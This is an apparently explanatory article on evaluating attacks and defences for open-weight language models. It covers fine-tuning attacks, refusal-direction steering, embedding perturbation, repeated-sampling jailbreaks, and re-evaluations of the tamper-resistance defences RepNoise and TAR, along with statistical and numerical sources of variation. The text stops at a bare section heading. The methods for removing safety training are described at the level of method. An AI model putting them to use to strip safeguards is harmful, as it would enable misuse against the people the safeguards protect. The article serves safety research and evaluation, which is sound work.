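# Reproducible evaluation of attacks and defences on open-weight language models

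## Open-weight models, interventions and evaluation harnesses

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them, but anyone who has the weights can try to undo that training. Researchers therefore attack the models to test how robust their safeguards are, and propose defences intended to be more robust. They might report, for example, that an attack succeeds 80% of the time and that a defence reduces this to 10%. Research groups often measure these rates so differently that nobody can tell which attack is stronger or which defence is better.

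### What changes when the weights are public

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The weights are the numbers that define the calculation in each layer. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while the model runs. The activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes afresh for every input. Someone who has the model's files can change both the weights and the activations, while someone who uses the model through a company's website can only send and receive text.

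Most of the protections around a closed model depend on that difference. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four classes: limits on what the model knows, training that makes it refuse, controls such as content filters, and access rules that keep malicious users out. Filters and access rules need an operator between the user and the model, which a downloaded model doesn't have. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but the user can choose not to run it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer also can't watch for misuse or recall the model. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b,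 which had over 3 million monthly downloads when the paper was written.

The remaining defences are those the developer has built into the weights. They aim to preserve a safeguard even after somebody has changed the model, while keeping the model useful for everything else. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to weights or activations. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) claimed that adversaries could not remove the safeguards added by their training method, TAR, even after hundreds of steps of further training, and that benign capabilities survived. The second claim matters because a defence could also prevent harmful use by making the model produce gibberish. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a defence can only make tampering harder. If they are right,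 evaluations of tamper resistance need to measure how much training and data it takes to remove a safeguard.

### Three kinds of intervention

An intervention is a change to a model's weights or internal activations, made to attack, defend or study the model.

Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small set of examples. It changes the weights, so whoever does it can save and share the modified model. A fine-tuning attack is further training that aims to remove a model's safeguards or restore a capability they suppress. Fine-tuning on harmless data for an ordinary purpose can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Dombrowski and colleagues test for this separately.

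Activation steering adds, removes or rotates a direction in a model's activations while the model generates text, without changing its weights. A layer's activations are a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts or behaviours. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified one such direction in each of several chat models. Removing it largely disabled refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal remains unsettled, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) cites later work that found several independent directions. Activation steering also has many uses besides attack, including controlling a model's persona and reducing its fabrications.

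Perturbing input embeddings means changing the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model's first layer. Someone who runs the model can feed in values that match no token, whereas a typed prompt is limited to the model's fixed vocabulary. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, proposed this as an attack on open models and found that it triggered harmful behaviour more efficiently than prompt attacks or fine-tuning.

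A defence that withstands one kind of attack can fail against another. Most work on tamper resistance has concentrated on harmful fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls this an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because users who host a model themselves can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

### The case for testing with tampering attacks

Attackers can tamper with open-weight models, so a test that only tries prompts leaves out part of the threat. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason to include tampering in tests, which would also apply to closed models. A prompt test can only show that a model behaves at least as badly as the worst output the testers found. They cannot search all prompts, because there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens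 than particles in the known universe. Evaluators could stress a model harder than its users will, just as engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load.

Their main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and eight methods of unlearning, which is training that tries to remove particular knowledge, in this case of biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. They took eight checkpoints from each method and added one publicly released TAR model, then ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks against the resulting 65 models. They measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

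The original model scored 70%. The method that did best on the combined measure of forgetting and usefulness reduced this to 26%. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack brought the score back to 66%.

Across the whole set, the stronger of two types of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 as a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team. Fine-tuning results therefore gave a fairly reliable cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. They added less to predictions of the worst prompt attack, where including tampering results among four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83.

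The evidence is limited because every model descends from the same Llama model, and eight states saved during one training run are hardly independent cases. The tampering results were also poor predictors of performance on a different biology evaluation from the Institute. The argument for open weights does not depend on these correlations, but developers have been slow to act on it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

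### Following one result through a harness

Suppose a paper reports that a fine-tuning attack raises a model's compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 80%. The software that produces such figures is called an evaluation harness. It loads a model, applies an intervention, runs the tests and scores the outputs, and the researchers make choices at every stage.

1. Load the model. The harness fetches a model revision, which is one exact saved state of the model's files, and a commit hash (a unique string of characters) identifies it. A model release is a separately named version of a model and may itself have several revisions, so the release name alone does not settle which files the researchers tested. They also choose the numerical precision and the chat template, the fixed text and control tokens that mark system, user and model turns.

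2. Apply the intervention. Here the researchers choose the method, its data and the attack budget, meaning the training steps, queries, computation or configurations an attacker may use. They also choose a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator and so fixes data order, initial values or sampling. And they decide whether to run the attack once or to try many configurations and keep the best.

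3. Run the episodes. An episode is one complete test, from the first prompt to the score, including its turns, attempts and stopping rule. Somebody has to pick the harmful requests, decide how many attempts each one gets, and set how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.

4. Judge the outputs. The judge is a person, classifier or language model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. It may answer yes or no, or give a grade such as the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether a response complies and how specific and convincing it is. The choice of judge is far from a formality. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from adversarial tests and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance.

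5. Test the remaining capability. A clumsy attack can leave a model that agrees to everything and knows nothing. The researchers pick a test of ability and decide how large a drop they will tolerate before they stop calling the attack a success. The wording of the test matters as well: Dombrowski and colleagues read off which answer letter the model rates most probable, so that a refusal does not pass for ignorance.

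6. Aggregate. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts or episodes in which the attack reaches its stated goal. Others are possible. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the compliance rate by accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge, so a model that complies 90% of the time and answers half the questions correctly would score 0.45.

The 80% in the example depends on this whole chain of choices as much as on the attack. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined the pipeline from datasets to judges and found problems at each stage that sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

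### Reproducibility, replication and comparability

The complaint that results in this field do not hold up can refer to different problems. A failure of reproducibility occurs when the same code, run again on the same model and data, gives a different number. If an independent team writes its own implementation, collects its own data and reaches a different conclusion, that is a failure of replication. These definitions follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Computing papers may use the two terms the other way round, as the Association for Computing Machinery did when it adopted them in 2016.

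Two papers' numbers are comparable if a reader can meaningfully rank them, which can be impossible even when both are perfectly reproducible. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that a comparison is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures the probability it is meant to estimate (measurement validity).

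Their example of incoherence comes from a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. One leaves the prompt unchanged and samples responses under 49 different generation settings; it scored 0.89. The other adds a suffix to the prompt and scored 0.31. But the researchers drew 392 responses per request for the first attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while they drew only one response for the second. If one response succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent responses succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, that probability is 98%. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 may be due to a better attack or mostly to the larger number of tries.

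A comparison between two papers can be invalid even when both count successes in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge errs towards "harmful" on one system and "harmless" on the other, the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%. Their analysis leaves out attacks that rely on access to the weights, which they say need a different setup. Still, the problem with repeated tries seems to carry over directly to these attacks, since the best result from many fine-tuning runs is a different quantity from the result of a single run, even if papers use the same name for both.

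### Worst cases, averages and budgets

A claim that a safeguard resists tampering must hold for whichever attack an opponent chooses. If *B* is the attack budget and *s*(*a*) is the success rate of attack *a*, the claim concerns the maximum of *s*(*a*) over every attack that *B* allows, so one successful attack refutes it. Benchmark authors often report the mean of *s*(*a*) over the attacks they ran, which can be much lower. For example, if a defence stops nine attacks completely but fails against a tenth 90% of the time, the mean is 9%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth attack will succeed 90% of the time. Adding more weak attacks to the benchmark would lower the mean further without improving the defence.

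An average gives some idea of how long an attacker would have to search, which is why *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a shared harness, reports one next to the maximum. An average is arguably the better measure of accidental damage by well-meaning users, since they are not looking for the worst case.

A worst-case claim means little unless it states the attacker's budget. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, advise researchers to confine their claims to well-defined threat models, meaning explicit assumptions about what the attacker can do. Even a careful paper can leave the budget unclear. Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models took 16 training steps or fewer, but the settings in their appendix include runs of 25 and 50 steps. The number of steps is also an odd measure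 of an attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues remark that a defence might withstand thousands of steps and still fall to an attacker with a few minutes and tens of dollars.

The maximum that testers report can be lower than the true maximum because they try only a finite list of attacks. It can also be too high, since a search that keeps the best of many noisy runs selects partly for luck.

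## Statistical theory and repeated runs: how much results vary by chance

An attack success rate is usually measured on a few hundred prompts at most, and often in a single run of the attack. Other prompts or another seed would have given a different number for the same model and attack. Elementary statistics can show how large such differences should be, which helps a reader decide whether a gap between two published results needs an explanation other than chance.

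### The margin of error on a success rate

The simplest model treats each prompt as the toss of a biased coin. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on a random prompt from a large population of harmful requests, and researchers test *n* such prompts once each, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the measured rate, roughly its typical distance from *p*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* in about 95% of such tests.

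Beyer and colleagues apply this model to a test with 75 successes in 150 prompts. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/150) = 0.0408, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.417 to 0.583, so the test shows only that the underlying probability is probably between 42% and 58%. Many tests are smaller. Beyer and colleagues found published evaluations with only 40, 50 or 100 prompts, and the commonly used datasets contain between 100 and 500.

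A comparison has to allow for the errors of both rates. For two independent rates near 50%, each from 150 prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25/150) = 0.058. The gap must exceed 1.96 times that, about 11 points, before it stands out from chance at the usual 5% level. The same formulas give these figures for other test sizes, in percentage points:

| Prompts per attack | 95% margin on one rate near 50% | Gap needed between two independent rates |
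|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 | 22 |
| 50 | ±14 | 20 |
| 100 | ±10 | 14 |
| 150 | ±8 | 11 |
| 500 | ±4 | 6 |

If an attack really is 11 points better, about half of all repetitions with 150 prompts per attack would show a smaller gap and miss this threshold. The true difference has to be about 16 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Evaluators can detect smaller differences between two attacks by running both on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the attacks succeed on 83 and 67 of the same 150 prompts. With independent samples, that gap of 10.7 points would fall just short of significance at the 5% level. But if the results differ on only 30 prompts, and the first attack succeeds on 23 of those, the evidence of a difference is much stronger. McNemar's test calculates the probability that 30 tosses of a fair coin would split at least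 that unevenly, which is about 0.5%. The test needs the result for every prompt, so readers can't run it if a paper reports only the two overall success rates.

The 1.96 rule fails when an attack's success rate is near 0%, as it should be against a good defence. If an attack fails on all 150 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But an attack with a true success rate of 2% would fail on all 150 about 5% of the time, so a reported 0% means something like "probably below 2%".

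Beyer and colleagues expect the real uncertainty to exceed the binomial figure, because the model's random choice of words adds noise and the test prompts may differ from the requests that matter. They also show that key results Guan and colleagues reported in 2024 would have been inconclusive at the 5% level with public datasets alone.

### Where the variation comes from

The choice of prompts is one source of chance variation in the results. A fine-tuning attack also depends on its random seed, so two runs with different seeds produce different models. Each model then usually samples its words at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Rounding errors can change an output even when researchers fix every seed.

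Collecting more data of one kind does little about the other kinds. Suppose researchers run an attack with *R* seeds, test every resulting model on the same *n* prompts and draw *m* responses to each prompt. Ignoring interactions (a seed might help on some prompts and hurt on others), the variance of the overall success rate is roughly

σ²(prompts)/*n* + σ²(seeds)/*R* + σ²(responses)/(*nRm*).

Here each σ² measures how much results vary across prompts, seeds or responses. With a single attack run, adding prompts does not reduce the seed term. If success rates vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, one run on 150 prompts has a total standard error of about 11 points, and one run on 15,000 prompts still has a standard error of about 10. Seeds also matter in the re-evaluations of two published defences, RepNoise and TAR.

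This formula has no separate term for rounding errors. When they change a response, the effect is similar to sampling the response again, and when they change the course of fine-tuning, it is similar to using a different random seed.

### Repeating the same prompts

Suppose researchers draw 20 responses to each of 50 prompts and treat them as 1,000 independent trials. The binomial formula would give a margin of about 3 percentage points either way, which is far too small if they want to generalise to other prompts. The attack succeeds easily on some prompts and almost never on others, so after the first few responses to a prompt, the rest are fairly predictable.

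Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. If every prompt either always succeeds or always fails, ρ is 1 and the repeats add no information. If all prompts have the same success probability, ρ is 0 and every response counts as an independent trial. Multiplying the binomial variance for all the responses by the design effect gives the variance of the measured rate, so dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials.

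With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 95 independent trials and the margin is about 10 points. Testing another 50 prompts in the same way would double the equivalent number of trials, whereas unlimited repeats of the original 50 would raise it only to 50/0.5 = 100.

Whether to apply the correction depends on the claim. If the researchers only want the success rate on those 50 prompts, perhaps because everyone in the field uses the same 50, differences between prompts are no longer a source of error, and the margin shrinks to about 2 points. If they want to estimate the success rate on harmful requests in general, they need the correction, and the same data give a much less precise estimate.

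ρ depends on model settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so repeats are nearly identical and ρ is close to 1. Chouldechova and colleagues found that at higher temperatures, the success probability of many prompts rose from practically zero, while other prompts became less likely to succeed. Researchers should learn more from repeats at higher temperatures, although repeats still don't replace new prompts.

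Near-duplicate prompts create a similar problem, since an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. Beyer and colleagues note that most prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, have a highly repetitive structure. Testing a hundred of them may therefore provide considerably less information than a hundred independent tests.

Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap. They resample whole prompts, keeping all the responses to each prompt together, and measure how much the rate varies between resamples. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) follows the same principle when studying individual tokens, resampling whole sequences or questions because tokens within a sequence are not independent.

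### The mean and the maximum

If an attack works in 20% of runs, someone who tries it five times independently has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one success. The 67% figure is relevant only if they can recognise a success.

A reader can't convert a success rate per attempt into the share of prompts that succeed at least once in *K* attempts without knowing how the successes are spread over the prompts. If every prompt has a 20% chance per attempt, 67% of them succeed at least once in five attempts. If a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the share is still 20% after five attempts. In general, the share is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*K* over the prompts, where *p*ᵢ is the success probability of prompt *i* on each attempt. For a given mean probability, any spread in these probabilities lowers the share.

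Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect when they re-examined an attack by Huang and colleagues that leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the model's generation settings. They tested 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, drawing 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all the settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because more prompts had a small chance of success and 49 attempts were enough to produce one. Huang and colleagues had claimed that some settings make a model more vulnerable, but on this evidence most of the gain came from combining more random sampling with many attempts.

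Repetition alone can make a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks, sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, and counted a success if any of 50 responses complied. The success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 0.88, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had scored below 0.6 on Llama 2. The two studies did not use identical judges, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, anyone who presents a new jailbreak with a many-attempt score should show that it beats plain repetition. More attempts also give the judge more chances to wrongly count a response as compliant, which can raise such scores further.

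Researchers who keep every response can report both quantities from the same data. If *c* of *m* responses to a prompt succeed and *K* ≤ *m*, an unbiased estimate of the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *K*)/C(*m*, *K*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Published records often lack the necessary detail. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because they could not reanalyse the logged data from earlier work for this reason.

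### Selecting the best run

When researchers report the best of many configurations, chance inflates the result more as the measurements get noisier and the search gets longer. Suppose that 20 attack configurations all have a true success rate of 50%, and that independent, roughly normal noise with a standard deviation of 4 points affects each measurement. The highest of the 20 measurements will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true rate, at about 57.5%. With 5 configurations the excess is about 1.2 standard deviations, and with 10 it is about 1.5. A longer search therefore makes the best attack look stronger even when all the configurations are equally effective.

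For an attacker, only part of this luck is error. A lucky fine-tuning seed produces weights that the attacker can keep, copy and reuse, so the maximum over seeds may describe a real capability. A lucky draw of responses from those weights will not repeat, and a high score from a lucky choice of test prompts gives no evidence about other requests. To separate lasting capability from these other kinds of luck, researchers can select the best model on one set of prompts and measure it again on new prompts with new response draws. To estimate how well the attack works for someone who runs it only once, they also need new fine-tuning seeds.

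The same bias can favour a defence. A developer who trains a defence with several seeds and publishes the result for the most resistant model will understate how often the attack succeeds against a typical one.

### One steering attack with three seeds

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, studied an activation steering attack that adds a random direction, determined by the seed, to a model's activations at a chosen layer. They applied it to each intermediate layer in turn, using the first 100 AdvBench prompts, and had a language model judge the responses.

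They summarise the results in two ways. The peak-layer rate is the success rate at the single layer where the attack works best. The any-layer rate is the share of prompts for which the attack succeeds at one or more layers. Both involve a maximum, but the any-layer rate allows a different layer for every prompt and so gives the attack many more chances. All the results in the main text use seed 42. An appendix adds two further seeds for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model and the Instruct model that Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests:

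| Model | Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 45 | Seed 48 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Any layer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Base | Peak layer | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Instruct | Any layer | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Instruct | Peak layer | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

Gu and colleagues call the variation in the any-layer rate negligible and the variation in the peak-layer rate "not substantial". The any-layer rate is indeed stable, although a rate so close to 100% has little room to vary. Their description of the peak-layer rate is hard to accept for the Instruct model, where the rate varies by 23 points. With 100 prompts, the binomial standard error at this level is 5 points, less than half the observed standard deviation. If the three seeds were equally effective, the probability of differences this large would be about 0.5%, according to a chi-squared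 test. All three seeds were tested on the same prompts, but the test treats them as independent samples, which probably makes it too conservative. For the base model, the same test gives 28%, so chance in the individual outcomes could explain the variation in that row.

Which model appears more vulnerable also depends on the seed. With seed 42, the base model's peak-layer rate is 24 points higher than the Instruct model's, a difference a reader would naturally attribute to Meta's safety training, but with seed 48 it is 10 points lower. Three seeds are too few to tell which model is more vulnerable, because the 95% interval for the Instruct model's mean over seeds alone runs from about 0.26 to 0.83.

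The choice of seed affects the paper's other comparisons too. Gu and colleagues report that a stronger version of the attack, which computes its direction from the model's gradients, raises the Instruct model's peak-layer rate from 0.41 to 0.82. But the 0.41 comes from the least effective of the three seeds. Compared with the most effective seed, at 0.65, the improvement would be 17 points instead of 41. On the same model, their defence lowers the peak-layer rate in their benchmark from 0.35 to 0.30. This 5-point change is hard to interpret because changing the seed can shift the result by more than 10 points.

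The results reported for seed 42 also differ slightly between the main results and the appendix. The base model's peak-layer rate is 0.69 in the main results and 0.66 in the appendix, and the Instruct model's any-layer rate is 0.96 and 0.92 respectively. Different response lengths might explain this, but the same seed can also give different results with the same settings.

### Why a fixed seed does not fix the output

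Greedy decoding often gives different text on repeated runs, even though it uses no random numbers and so shouldn't depend on the seed. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In another example, adding eight numbers that should sum to zero gave 102 different totals, depending on the order.

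A language model adds up thousands of numbers at every layer, and rounding differences in these sums slightly alter its scores for the possible next tokens. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab thinks that text generation varies between repeated runs mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of inputs that a graphics chip (GPU) processes together. Many engineers instead blame the chip's parallel processors, which may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. But the usual routines add in a fixed order, and 1,000 repetitions of the same matrix multiplication gave exactly the same answer. The routines choose that order partly according to the batch size, which on a shared server depends on what other users send.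 Researchers with their own machine avoid this, but they may still change the batch size between experiments, for example to fit a model into memory. Most standard routines are not batch-invariant, meaning that their result for a given input can change with the batch size.

Fine-tuning is even less predictable. Thinking Machines Lab mentions that the backward pass of FlashAttention, a common routine for computing gradients, can add numbers in whatever order the processors finish computing them. Two fine-tuning attacks with the same seed, data and machine could therefore produce slightly different weights.

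### How large the numerical effects are

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much these effects change benchmark scores. Their paper has appeared under two titles, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on mathematics and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Each model ran in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. They repeated everything in the number formats BF16 and FP16, which use 16 bits per number, and FP32, which uses 32. BF16 is the common choice and keeps the fewest significant digits.

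Accuracy varied most for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of competition problems. Across the 12 set-ups, its standard deviation was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. The length of the model's answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per problem in BF16. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24 and less than 1 on MATH500.

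The text changed much more than the scores did. On MATH500, over 90% of the reasoning model's responses differed in wording between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of these changes had little effect on accuracy, either because the final answer stayed the same or because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

Average accuracy still varied across six set-ups when Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled several answers per problem. On MATH500, with four answers per problem, the reasoning model's standard deviation across set-ups was 0.32 points in BF16 and 0.10 in FP32. On AIME'24, with 64 answers per problem, it was higher in FP32 (0.74) than in BF16 (0.37), which they attribute to the small number of problems. These figures are small, and on AIME'24 random sampling alone could produce differences of about that size. The format therefore seems unlikely to matter much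 once researchers average over many samples.

Later studies looked at single tokens. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared decoding a request alone with decoding it in a larger batch. In five models, the larger batch changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 was 0.48%. If such changes were independent, a 200-token answer at that rate would have a 62% chance of containing at least one.

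Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty confirmed that flips happen at near-ties. They ran a small Qwen model on 32,640 steps, alone and in a batch of 32, and found 62 flips, all among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. When they ran the same inputs alone twice, nothing changed. They also compared number formats and found 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The size of the rounding differences matched the number of binary digits in each format exactly: the smallest non-zero difference was 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32.

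They also found that the effect of batch size depended on input length. With inputs of 512 tokens, batch size made no difference. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the leading scores at more than half of the steps, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. Researchers who check their system at only one length could conclude that it is deterministic and then get different outputs at another.

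Greedy decoding hides some of the numerical variation, because the output changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, therefore measured the token probabilities themselves, for four models on several types of GPU. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied substantially, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The researchers infer that this variation will also affect text generated at temperatures above zero. Counting the tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 in a single run may give an estimate of how much the variation affects a model.

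None of these experiments measured an attack success rate. If harmful-request tests behave like the short-answer benchmarks, rounding should change a success rate measured over several hundred prompts by about one percentage point. That is less than the binomial margin of error and far less than the effect of the seed in the steering attack. Rounding is a greater risk for reasoning models and small test sets, and for fine-tuning, where the differences can build up over many steps.

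### The dispute over deterministic inference

Engineers can remove much of the numerical variation if they accept higher memory use or slower runs. Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant routines instead. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero originally produced 80 different completions, but only one with the new routines. The running time rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that the developers of SGLang,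 an open-source inference engine, built on this work.

Chu and colleagues recompute only the steps where the leading tokens are close. On two models, this restored identical outputs while checking 15% to 19% of steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train a model to have fewer such near-ties. After ordinary fine-tuning, 53.8% of the model's answers to school mathematics problems changed with the batch size. Their method reduced this to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

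If an unmodified model always gives the same output for the same input, researchers who study attacks can attribute any change after an intervention to the intervention. Exact reruns also make it much easier to find bugs and check surprising successes.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that determinism is the wrong goal because a language model defines a probability distribution over responses, and a single fixed response shows very little of it. They claim that deterministic tests systematically underestimate rare dangerous outputs, and simple arithmetic supports this. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 1% of the time, greedy decoding may never show it, while 100 random samples have a 63% chance of including it at least once. They also warn that determinism makes an exploit perfectly repeatable once an attacker has found it.

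But this is mainly an argument against testing each prompt once with greedy decoding. Deterministic software can still sample at random. An evaluator can draw 1,000 responses with 1,000 recorded seeds, estimate the distribution, and later reproduce any response exactly. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish randomness that the user chooses from variation caused by batching and rounding, and batch-invariant routines remove only the variation. Their objection does apply when people treat one repeatable score as a complete description of a model.

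They propose a weaker standard, distributional reproducibility, under which individual outputs may differ between runs but the frequencies of outcomes stay stable. This is probably the more realistic aim for work that passes between laboratories. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even its calculations that give identical results from run to run can give different ones on another type of GPU or software version. If a second group with different hardware gets different text from the same seeds, it should check whether the success rates agree within their margins of error.

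## Re-evaluations of published defences

Changing the seed moved the success rate of one steering attack by 23 points. It also determined whether two published defences against fine-tuning attacks, RepNoise and TAR, seemed to work at all. Qi and colleagues found the effect on the defences by rerunning the original tests on the protected models that the developers had released. They chose these defences because both teams had specified which attackers they were defending against and what would count as a failure, which made their claims easier to check.

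### How RepNoise and TAR work

Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise (2024) to stop an attacker from fine-tuning a chat model into answering harmful questions. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its knowledge of harmful topics in place. RepNoise training tries to destroy the internal information that a harmful answer would draw on, by minimising

*L*(ordinary data) − α*L*(harmful data) + β*L*(noise).

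The first two terms measure how badly the model predicts each kind of text. Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for predicting harmful answers badly. The last term measures how much the activations produced by harmful text differ from random noise at every layer. α and β set the balance between the terms. Rosati and colleagues reported that a protected version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

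Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR to keep hazardous knowledge out of an attacker's reach. Its training has two stages. The first resembles RepNoise and pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random vectors. The second rehearses attacks. The training code fine-tunes the current model as an attacker would, measures how confidently the attacked model predicts hazardous text, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, this stage minimises

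α × (average safety loss of attack(θ) over the simulated attacks) + β*L*(data to retain).

To work out exactly how a change in θ affects attack(θ), the developers would have to trace it through every step of the simulated attack. They instead treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They calculate the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) for the attacked model and apply it to the original one.

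According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 training steps, after tests against 28 "adversaries". The version they re-examined protects Llama-3-8B-Instruct against the recovery of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Before any attack, it scores about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the score expected from random guessing.

Rosati and colleagues had noted that RepNoise fails at high learning rates, which make each training step change the weights more, and that it may only work against harmful data like the data used to build it. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that attacks using LoRA largely broke TAR. LoRA is a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Tamirisa and colleagues also described a second version of TAR, meant to make models refuse harmful requests, as only marginally effective. Neither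 team considered attacks other than fine-tuning.

### Five seeds

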